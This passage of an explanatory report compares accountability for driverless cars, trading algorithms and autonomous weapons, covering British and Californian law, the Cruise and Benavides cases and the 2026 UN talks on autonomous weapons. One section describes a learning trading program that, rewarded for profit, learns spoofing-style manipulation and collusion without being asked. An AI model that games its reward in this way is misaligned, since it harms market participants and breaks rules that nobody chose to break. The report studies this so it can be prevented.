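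The two studies are compatible, because automation can make trading cheaper overall even if competition to be a few microseconds faster makes it more expensive than it needs to be. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found support for this in 2020 by studying rain, which disrupts the microwave links that the fastest firms use between Chicago and New York. When rain took away those firms' advantage, trading costs fell.

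Besides letting people trade cheaply, markets also serve to build information about companies into share prices. In 2018 Brian Weller examined how much of the news in companies' earnings reports was reflected in their share prices before the reports came out. Prices contained 9% to 13% less of that information where algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher. One explanation is that algorithms detect well-informed investors' orders and trade ahead of them, which makes research less profitable.

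There is hardly any record of how AI trading agents perform. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two weeks, two had made money and four had lost roughly 30% to 60%. Two weeks was too short to tell skill from luck in such a volatile market, and better models have since replaced all six.

### Why weapons have no comparable record

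Waymo's figures depend on counts of crashes and miles. Armed forces publish no equivalent counts for autonomous weapons, partly because an enemy could learn from a list of failures how to cause more of them. Because armed forces don't report how many times they launched a weapon or how long it searched, even a complete list of mistakes would not give an error rate.

The Patriot missile system's use in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is unusually well documented, but it involved too few engagements to show reliably how often the system attacks allied aircraft. Two of its 11 engagements (18%) were such attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

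The number of civilian deaths is also often disputed. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. People chose those targets, so the benchmark for human targeting is uncertain by a factor of about 30. Waymo and the IIHS researchers disagreed by a factor of five about the benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco.

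A weapon's past performance can also stop being a reliable guide within weeks. Ukraine's first satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shells had a success rate of about 70%. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had reduced it to 6%, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024. Waymo's cars also face changing conditions, but they don't face other drivers who are trying to make them crash.

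#### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could behave more ethically in war than human soldiers. A machine feels no fear or anger, and it doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. Human troops set a low standard in some respects. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

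That shows there is room for improvement, but not that a machine would provide it. The available figures mostly measure how often weapons hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise a Ukrainian drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Fewer misses should mean fewer stray explosions. But if the software has locked onto the wrong vehicle, better guidance makes the people inside more likely to die.

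Larry Lewis, the civilian harm adviser, studied classified data on Afghanistan from 2010 and 2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. This was so even though drones can watch a target for hours and American officials often described drone strikes as unusually precise. People controlled the drones in these strikes, so the finding is not about autonomy. It does show that a weapon's technical advantages do not reliably predict its effects, and that the evidence may be in files only the military can open.

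Suppose people wrongly attack civilians in 1% of cases. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used, a weapon would need 2.996 ÷ 0.01, or about 300, attacks without such an error to show that it does better. Ukraine and Russia launch far more drones than that, so the number of attacks needed is not the main obstacle to a test. An army could also run 300 trials on a test range, but the trials would need to include people who behave like real civilians and an opponent free to try new tricks.

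The answer would also depend on what the weapon replaced. A drone that locks onto one vehicle could easily be safer for bystanders than a barrage of unguided shells, and armies can reasonably claim that benefit. A munition that searches for its own targets would be much less likely to be safer than a drone with a working video link, because the pilot can see a child and steer the drone away.

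## Who answers when a machine causes harm

Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people will sometimes kill somebody or disrupt a market. This raises four questions, often with different answers: who pays, who is punished, who must explain what happened, and who must fix the system. For example, an insurer may pay for a crash it did nothing to cause, and a company may have to repair a fault that no court would punish.

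| Question | Driverless cars | Trading algorithms | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Insurers and companies | The trading firm | The state, if anyone |
| Who can face punishment? | The company, and in Britain people who hide safety information | The firm, careless managers, and traders who intend to manipulate prices | Soldiers and commanders with the required intent or knowledge |
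| Who must explain? | The company, to regulators | The firm, to regulators | The armed forces, usually after investigating themselves |
| Who must fix it? | The company | The firm | The armed forces and their suppliers |

### From the person in the seat to the company

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will change who answers for a car's driving when an authorised self-driving feature is on. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The immunity covers only the way the car drives, so a user-in-charge can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. It also has exceptions:

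- The car has told the person to take over and the time for doing so has run out. The person keeps the immunity if the offence happens because the car then failed to deal safely with the lack of a response.
- The person gets out and leaves the car illegally parked.
- The car enters a road without the person paying a required toll.
- The person knowingly uses the feature outside its authorised conditions after somebody has tampered with the car.

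Suppose a car drifts into the wrong lane and its user takes over a second before a collision. The user remains immune if the offence results from what the car did and they then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in that second. But anyone who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so a reliable record of when the system was on could decide a case.

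Responsibility for the driving passes to the company behind the system. Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If a car breaks a traffic rule, the government can fine the company, order it to prevent a repeat, or make it compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance". That could include drivers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, if the stop broke a traffic rule or a regulatory requirement.

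The Act reserves prison mainly for dishonesty. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information it has required, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a type of incident, and an incident of that type then kills or seriously injures someone. If the government requires it, a company must name an individual to answer for its safety information. If the company commits an offence, that individual is guilty of it too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

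The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes insurers compensate people hurt by a car that was driving itself, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* notes. An injured cyclist, for example, doesn't have to prove that the car's software was defective to be compensated. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

### How California police cite an empty car

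In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car and had no driver to cite, so they contacted the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. Since 1 July 2026 an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure:

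1. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer puts the notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address.
3. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

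The notice carries no set fine. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV investigates, decides what the company must correct, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company can't fix the problem. The DMV may take the same action against the permit if the company forwards a notice late.

A human driver usually faces a fine for an illegal turn, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company with thousands of cars. Losing a permit would matter a great deal, though the DMV is unlikely to revoke one over a single turn. The notices are probably most useful for counting repeated mistakes, although they leave out any that no officer sees. A hundred similar notices suggest a single software fault, which the company can correct in every car.

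### Crash reports and the Cruise case

Companies must also report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, under an order first issued in 2021. A 2026 NHTSA notice describes a lighter version of that order, which also covers driver assistance systems. Reports of the most severe crashes are due within five days and the rest monthly. Less severe crashes of driverless cars must be reported only if property damage exceeds a threshold, and two companies no longer both have to report the same crash unless their information differs. This should remove many trivial reports, but a car that gently bumps a post may have the same perception fault as one that later hits a person.

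In 2023 the first report of a crash was due within a day. That October, Cruise omitted the most important fact about a crash in San Francisco, which was that its car had hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise staff met the DMV and the highway patrol the day after the crash. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and they did not disclose that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

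Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a different account of the meetings. It concluded, in findings that Cruise published, that staff had played the full video, or tried to, for regulators and other officials. In three meetings, a poor internet connection had probably prevented people from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud and let the video "speak for itself". Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel called this approach passive and said it reflected "a basic misunderstanding" of what regulators need to know.

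The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists both unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds, so Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had been candid. But in its order the DMV also treated Cruise's omission as a danger in itself, because it had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

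The criminal case was only about what Cruise had reported. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, explains that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash but left the dragging out of its written report, and did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, and it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

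Britain's five-year maximum sentence could apply to filing a report like Cruise's. The 14-year maximum would not have applied, because the woman was hurt before Cruise withheld anything.

A company may have to fix its software even if someone was sitting behind the wheel. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes of cars running Avride's driving system, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August because they could change lanes or merge without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. A more attentive monitor might have prevented some of those crashes, but correcting the fault in every car required a software change.

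### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver assistance feature, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

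McGee settled with the victims' side. Tesla went to trial, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the compensation is $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. That puts the total at about

($19.5 million + $23.1 million) ÷ 0.33 ≈ $129 million.

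The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's 33% share of the fault did not reduce this amount, so it owes about $243 million in all.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and because Tesla had always told drivers to pay attention. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to check that they were watching. These arguments are compatible, because a driver can be reckless in a way the manufacturer should have expected.

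It probably also mattered that Benavides and Angulo had not chosen to rely on Autopilot and could not have supervised it. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, by contrast, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) asked for a reversal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objected to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and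 Georgia asked the court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal could still change who pays. Under the British insurance law, a victim could be paid much sooner, but not in a case like this one, because Autopilot requires constant supervision and the car would not count as driving itself.

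### Why a trading firm answers for its algorithm

A trading firm answers for its algorithm's orders because exchanges and regulators treat them as the firm's own. It makes little difference whether a harmful order came from a bug, a typing error or software that the firm bought. Under RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, a firm remains fully responsible for meeting its duties even when it buys software from an outside supplier, which would include a language model.

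Regulators can also penalise a firm for inadequate trading controls without showing that anyone meant harm. On that basis, Citigroup paid £61.6 million in fines after a typing mistake, and Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty after a faulty software update. The firm normally bears its own trading losses as well, unless the exchange cancels the trades. But an investor who sold shares at a bad price during Citigroup's five-minute crash would struggle to recover the loss, and the fines don't go to investors.

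#### Named managers

A large firm can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Britain therefore also holds individuals accountable through the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the PRA expects banks to make one of them responsible for algorithmic trading. To penalise such a manager for a failing in that area, a regulator must show that:

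- the firm broke a rule;
- the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

The third condition protects a manager who tested an algorithm properly and was unlucky. It also gives managers a reason to keep test results and record why they chose each limit. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps before a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Such cases are rare, and the published penalties over Citigroup's crash named no individual manager.

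In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee argued that with AI, as on a human trading desk, "the buck stops with the manager". Managers often understand a complex model only through a simplified explanation of it. If the model then behaves differently from the explanation, Hall argued, the manager is still responsible because they chose that model over a simpler one.

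#### Manipulation without a manipulator

Offences that require intent are harder to apply. American law bans spoofing, placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. A spoofer might post large offers to sell, wait for other traders to lower their prices, buy at the lower price and then cancel the offers. In 2015 a jury in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the ban. His programs had placed and cancelled the orders, but their programmer testified that Coscia had asked for decoys.

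A program that learns from experience could learn the same tactic without anyone asking for it. Suppose it is rewarded for profit and tries different orders. If cancelling large sell offers after making a small purchase turns out to be profitable, it will do this more often. Takanobu Mizuta showed in a 2020 simulation that a program could learn to manipulate a market in this way without its builder intending it. Prosecutors would find no evidence that anyone had asked for decoys, and the firm could truthfully testify that it wanted only profit.

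Examining the programmer's state of mind doesn't solve the problem. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether a cryptocurrency exchange could reverse trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market price. The answer depended partly on what one side knew about the other's mistake, and the judges looked at what the programmer knew. But that program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. The programmer of a learning system may know very little about the strategy it eventually adopts.

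Collusion raises a similar difficulty, because competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement or some other contact between firms, and programs can learn to keep prices high without either.

The market abuse rules in Britain and the EU define manipulation partly by its effect, including orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore penalise a firm for its trading program's orders without proving that anyone intended to mislead. American regulators can also rely on recklessness in some manipulation cases. Staff who see the program placing misleading orders and leave it running can no longer claim ignorance. It is still hard to convict a person of a crime for conduct that nobody chose or noticed.

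Hall proposed several ways to prevent such conduct. Firms could train an agent on the regulator's rule book and repeat the training so that later updates don't erase it. They could test it in simulated markets with other agents, using scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, and check whether it follows the rules even when it could break them undetected. They could also let machine learning find trading signals but leave the trading to a simpler program. He wanted stop limits and a kill switch whichever of these methods firms used.

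A program trained on the rule book would learn little from a ban on orders that a trader "intends" to cancel, because honest firms also cancel most of their orders. Someone would have to define the ban in terms of observable conduct, such as repeatedly posting large orders on one side of the market, trading on the other and cancelling within a second. Regulators could apply the same test to a firm's records and hold the firm responsible for the pattern, regardless of intent. But if the definition were too narrow, a learning program would learn exactly which conduct to avoid, while a broader one could penalise ordinary trading.

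### State and command responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and an attack by a weapon they launched counts as their conduct. Additional Protocol I requires a state that breaks the law of armed conflict to pay compensation where the case demands it. In general, nobody has to prove which officer or engineer was at fault. But civilian deaths do not always mean that a state broke the law, and state immunity usually prevents courts in other countries from hearing claims against it.

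Payment therefore depends largely on politics. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. An explanation may also take a long time, as it has for the missile strike on the school in Minab.

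Punishing an individual requires more, because under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the person does it intentionally. This normally means that they wanted the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knows that the imaginary munition makes far more errors in fog than in clear weather, and launches it in fog among 40 civilian vehicles, accepts a 98% chance of at least one error. A court might infer knowledge from that. A commander who has seen only the munition's average error rate of 1% could plausibly deny such knowledge.

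Command responsibility covers commanders who fail to stop other people's crimes. Under the same statute, a military commander is guilty if:

1. forces under their effective command and control committed a crime;
2. the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that those forces were committing it or about to;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or have it investigated;
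4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly because a machine can't commit a crime. If a munition attacks a bus and no soldier intended that, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. The doctrine also requires knowledge, and while earlier errors of the same kind would put a commander on notice, a new type of error might not. Human Rights Watch made both points in *Mind the Gap* (2015). The doctrine still applies when soldiers deliberately misuse an autonomous weapon and their commander ignores it.

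### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that this problem is moral as well as legal. His argument concerns weapons that learn and choose for themselves to a degree that makes their actions hard to predict:

1. A war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer is not a fair candidate. If the weapon really chooses for itself, it may do things that its programmer neither intended nor could foresee, and the programmer may have warned its users about this.
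3. The commander is not a fair candidate either. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less its actions follow from the commander's orders.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because punishment requires someone who can suffer from it.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such a weapon is unethical.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do. The argument applies poorly to a Phalanx gun, whose rules are fixed and whose crew can predict what it will fire at. It applies much better to a drone that learns during a campaign which vehicles to attack.

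The most direct reply is to reject step 3. Someone who releases a dangerous dog into a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is responsible because they knew it might bite one. Likewise, a commander who deploys an unpredictable weapon near civilians has chosen to risk harming them. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon even if nobody controls the particular attack. This reply is convincing when the commander knew about the risk, but weaker when the tests were thorough, the commander kept within the approved limits and the weapon still did something nobody had foreseen.

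Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a different solution in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does, and the weapon would not be used unless someone volunteered. This would give that person a strong reason to demand good tests and tight limits. The objection is that agreeing to take responsibility doesn't make someone guilty. If a minister volunteers and the weapon fails in a way that no one could have prevented, imprisoning the minister looks like punishing a willing scapegoat.

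A state can pay whether or not anyone is guilty, and a named official can have a duty to explain the failure and get it fixed. Agreeing on these duties in advance works well. Of the four questions, only the one about punishment depends on what a particular person knew and could control, so Sparrow's gap remains there. How much the gap matters depends on whether step 1 is right. Wars already involve deaths for which nobody deserves punishment, such as those caused by an unforeseeable mechanical failure, and few people think one such death makes a war unjust. The stronger worry is that armies could make such cases routine, and choose weapons that leave nobody to blame.

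### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a valve had stuck open, and the light on their panel showed only that it had received the signal to close.

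In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over the pedestrian's death in the Tempe crash. The test driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody else at Uber was convicted, although the company's decisions about braking and staffing had left her attention as the only safeguard.

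It is less clear that the test driver lacked control. The operators at Three Mile Island were working with a misleading instrument, but she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks, Arizona's governor suspended its testing there, and it changed its cars and procedures before it resumed testing elsewhere. Elish's idea therefore fits who was punished much better than who paid or who had to fix the system.

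The Benavides jury could assign 67% of the fault to a distracted driver and the rest to the company whose system he was using, but a criminal court can't divide guilt this way. Prosecutors can charge a company as well as a driver, but video of someone looking at a phone is much simpler evidence than years of decisions about staffing and braking. The person nearest the machine is therefore easier to prosecute, even when the company's failures are just as real.

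Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge directly guards against this, but it would not have protected the Tempe test driver or George McGee, because it applies only to authorised vehicles that can drive safely without anyone watching the road. Test drivers and people using driver assistance must watch the road, so they still risk taking most of the blame.

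## The dispute over how much human control weapons require

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, prosecutors may find nobody to charge. Governments have discussed since 2014 whether a new treaty should limit what these weapons may do in the first place. Most say they want one, but in November 2026 governments agreed only to two more years of work on a text that may never be legally binding.

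### A forum in which any state can block a decision

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is mostly general, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners often cite the 1995 laser protocol because it banned a weapon before armies had put it into regular use. The last protocol to restrict a weapon was the revised mines protocol of 1996, though a 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

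The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. This rule keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, and they are more likely to obey limits they have accepted. But it also lets each of them veto limits on its own weapons.

The talks moved from informal meetings to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years.

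### What the experts agreed in September 2026

American and Russian opposition still put an agreement in doubt on 4 September 2026, the group's last day (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted its report by consensus that night.

Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening, and the attack must be lethal. A November 2024 draft used the words "identify and/or select", which would have included a weapon that did only one of the two.

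Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch put two interpretations on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first was that a system is judged by what it can do, as the group had considered and rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. The second was that a "specific group of targets" means a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system counts as autonomous.

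The characterisation therefore covers Harpy, a munition that searches for types of radar, but probably not a drone that can only follow the vehicle its pilot marked. A drone that can both search for types of target and follow a marked one would be covered even if its crew always picked the target, so outsiders could classify it without knowing which setting or order the crew had used. The drawback is that the characterisation also covers a great many weapons that people control closely.

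#### Sari's objections

Aurel Sari, a specialist in the law of war at the University of Exeter, argued on EJIL: Talk! that the wording leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts, including one quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), referred to "functionally integrated" components. That phrase limited the system to parts that the weapon needs in order to work. It would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it.

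In den Bosch said that "operating together" means the same thing. Sari doubted this, because parts of a network can operate together much more loosely. One sensor may detect a target, another confirm it and any of several launchers fire, and the combination may differ from one attack to the next. The word "capable" widens the scope further. A sensor or data system might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack, and might then need its own legal review. The characterisation could then cover targeting software like Maven when it feeds information to an autonomous weapon, although such software usually falls outside the rules on autonomous weapons. Sari found it unclear whether the group intended this.

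#### Human judgement and control

The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. The phrase combines "control", the word treaty supporters prefer, with "judgment", the word in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. According to Italy's delegate, people may exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly. The report also lists measures to put them into practice, and requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

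Governments already disagree about how much human control weapons require. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the two terms "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control. It also held that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has authorised beforehand. This describes bounded authority in general and would permit a search lasting ten minutes or a week.

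#### What the group dropped

Several stricter provisions disappeared on the way to consensus:

- Drafts up to December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. The draft of July 2026 did not.
- The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, also contained limits on manufacture and transfer. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture on 3 September. As he explained in a session that the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.
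- The report does not ban weapons that target people.

Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed matters that still need work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. These are large omissions for weapons that learn, because the version that attacks may differ greatly from the one that was reviewed. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

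### How "negotiate a protocol" became "elaborate an instrument"

The parties met again from 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the report. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the main proposal through the week. Løvold favours binding rules, but the sequence of drafts is informative whatever one thinks of them:

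| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
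| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report.

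The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. The parties will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, Jurist reported. The verb "elaborate" is a smaller setback for supporters of a binding treaty than it sounds, because the UN has used it in mandates that produced treaties, including one on cybercrime. Their main losses were the word "protocol" and any commitment to prohibitions. Any party can still refuse a binding text in 2028.

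Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

#### Where governments stand

Governments set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records, and at the conference itself:

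| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. In September it asked for several more years of expert work and for states to share how they apply existing law |
| Russia | Finds no convincing case for new restrictions, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control |
| China | Supports developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate that all parties accept |
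| France | Could accept a mandate to negotiate, with bans on some systems and regulation of others |
| United Kingdom | Wants work to continue in the CCW under a mandate with broad support |
| Switzerland | Wants a binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Want a binding protocol, negotiated within a year |
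| India | Wants more time for structured discussion, and no parallel rules elsewhere |

In a 2022 working paper, China proposed a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. It would cover only weapons that combined several extreme features, one of which was that nobody could stop them after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

European governments disagree with one another mostly about how firm the text should be and how fast to write it. The United States and Russia ended up on the same side for different reasons. The American delegation praised the September report and proposed subgroups on legal and technical questions, while Russia saw little need for new rules.

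### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners and journalists cite several totals, which are not interchangeable:

| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 76 | Negotiations based on the experts' text, by 4 September 2026 |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one, by the middle of the Review Conference |
| 130 | A binding instrument in general |
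| 163 | A resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 |

The first total has grown from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research. In August, when it was just over 70, Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that only 66 of those states were CCW parties. The count of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as including states that are only "open to" negotiating, so "support" in the title is a little strong. The figure of 130 in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) also comes from the campaign, which put the number of opponents at about a dozen.

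The committee vote has the largest total partly because a yes vote required the least of governments. All 193 UN members can take part, a majority is enough, and the result is not binding. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the previous year's resolution, which 156 states backed, called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", so a government could vote for it and still oppose a treaty.

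None of these totals matters much because the forum works by consensus. Even if all 98 states were parties to the convention, they would make up 77% of its membership, which would be a comfortable majority in almost any other forum.

### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, banning those that target people, and restricting the rest. The experts' July draft already contained a version of the first ban, covering any use in which nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the group to keep that ban and add the other two measures.

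The ban on targeting people would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to tell soldiers from civilians and recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could use such weapons.

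The main proposed restriction would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC has also called for limits on area, duration and the number of attacks.

These rules would allow a weapon to destroy a tank with three people inside but not to search for one soldier on foot. This distinction makes more sense as a way to prevent mistakes than as a way to protect soldiers, because software can recognise a tank far more reliably than it can tell a rifle from a shovel, or a soldier running to attack from one running to surrender. Weapons following these rules would still miss some surrenders, because tank crews can surrender too.

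### One munition under two standards

"Meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" differ when applied to a munition like Harpy, though the terms can sound interchangeable. Suppose a commander sends a Harpy to search a circle 30 kilometres in radius, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, for two hours and attack any radar of a certain type.

| Question | "Appropriate human judgment", in the American directive | "Meaningful human control", in Article 36's version |
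|---|---|---|
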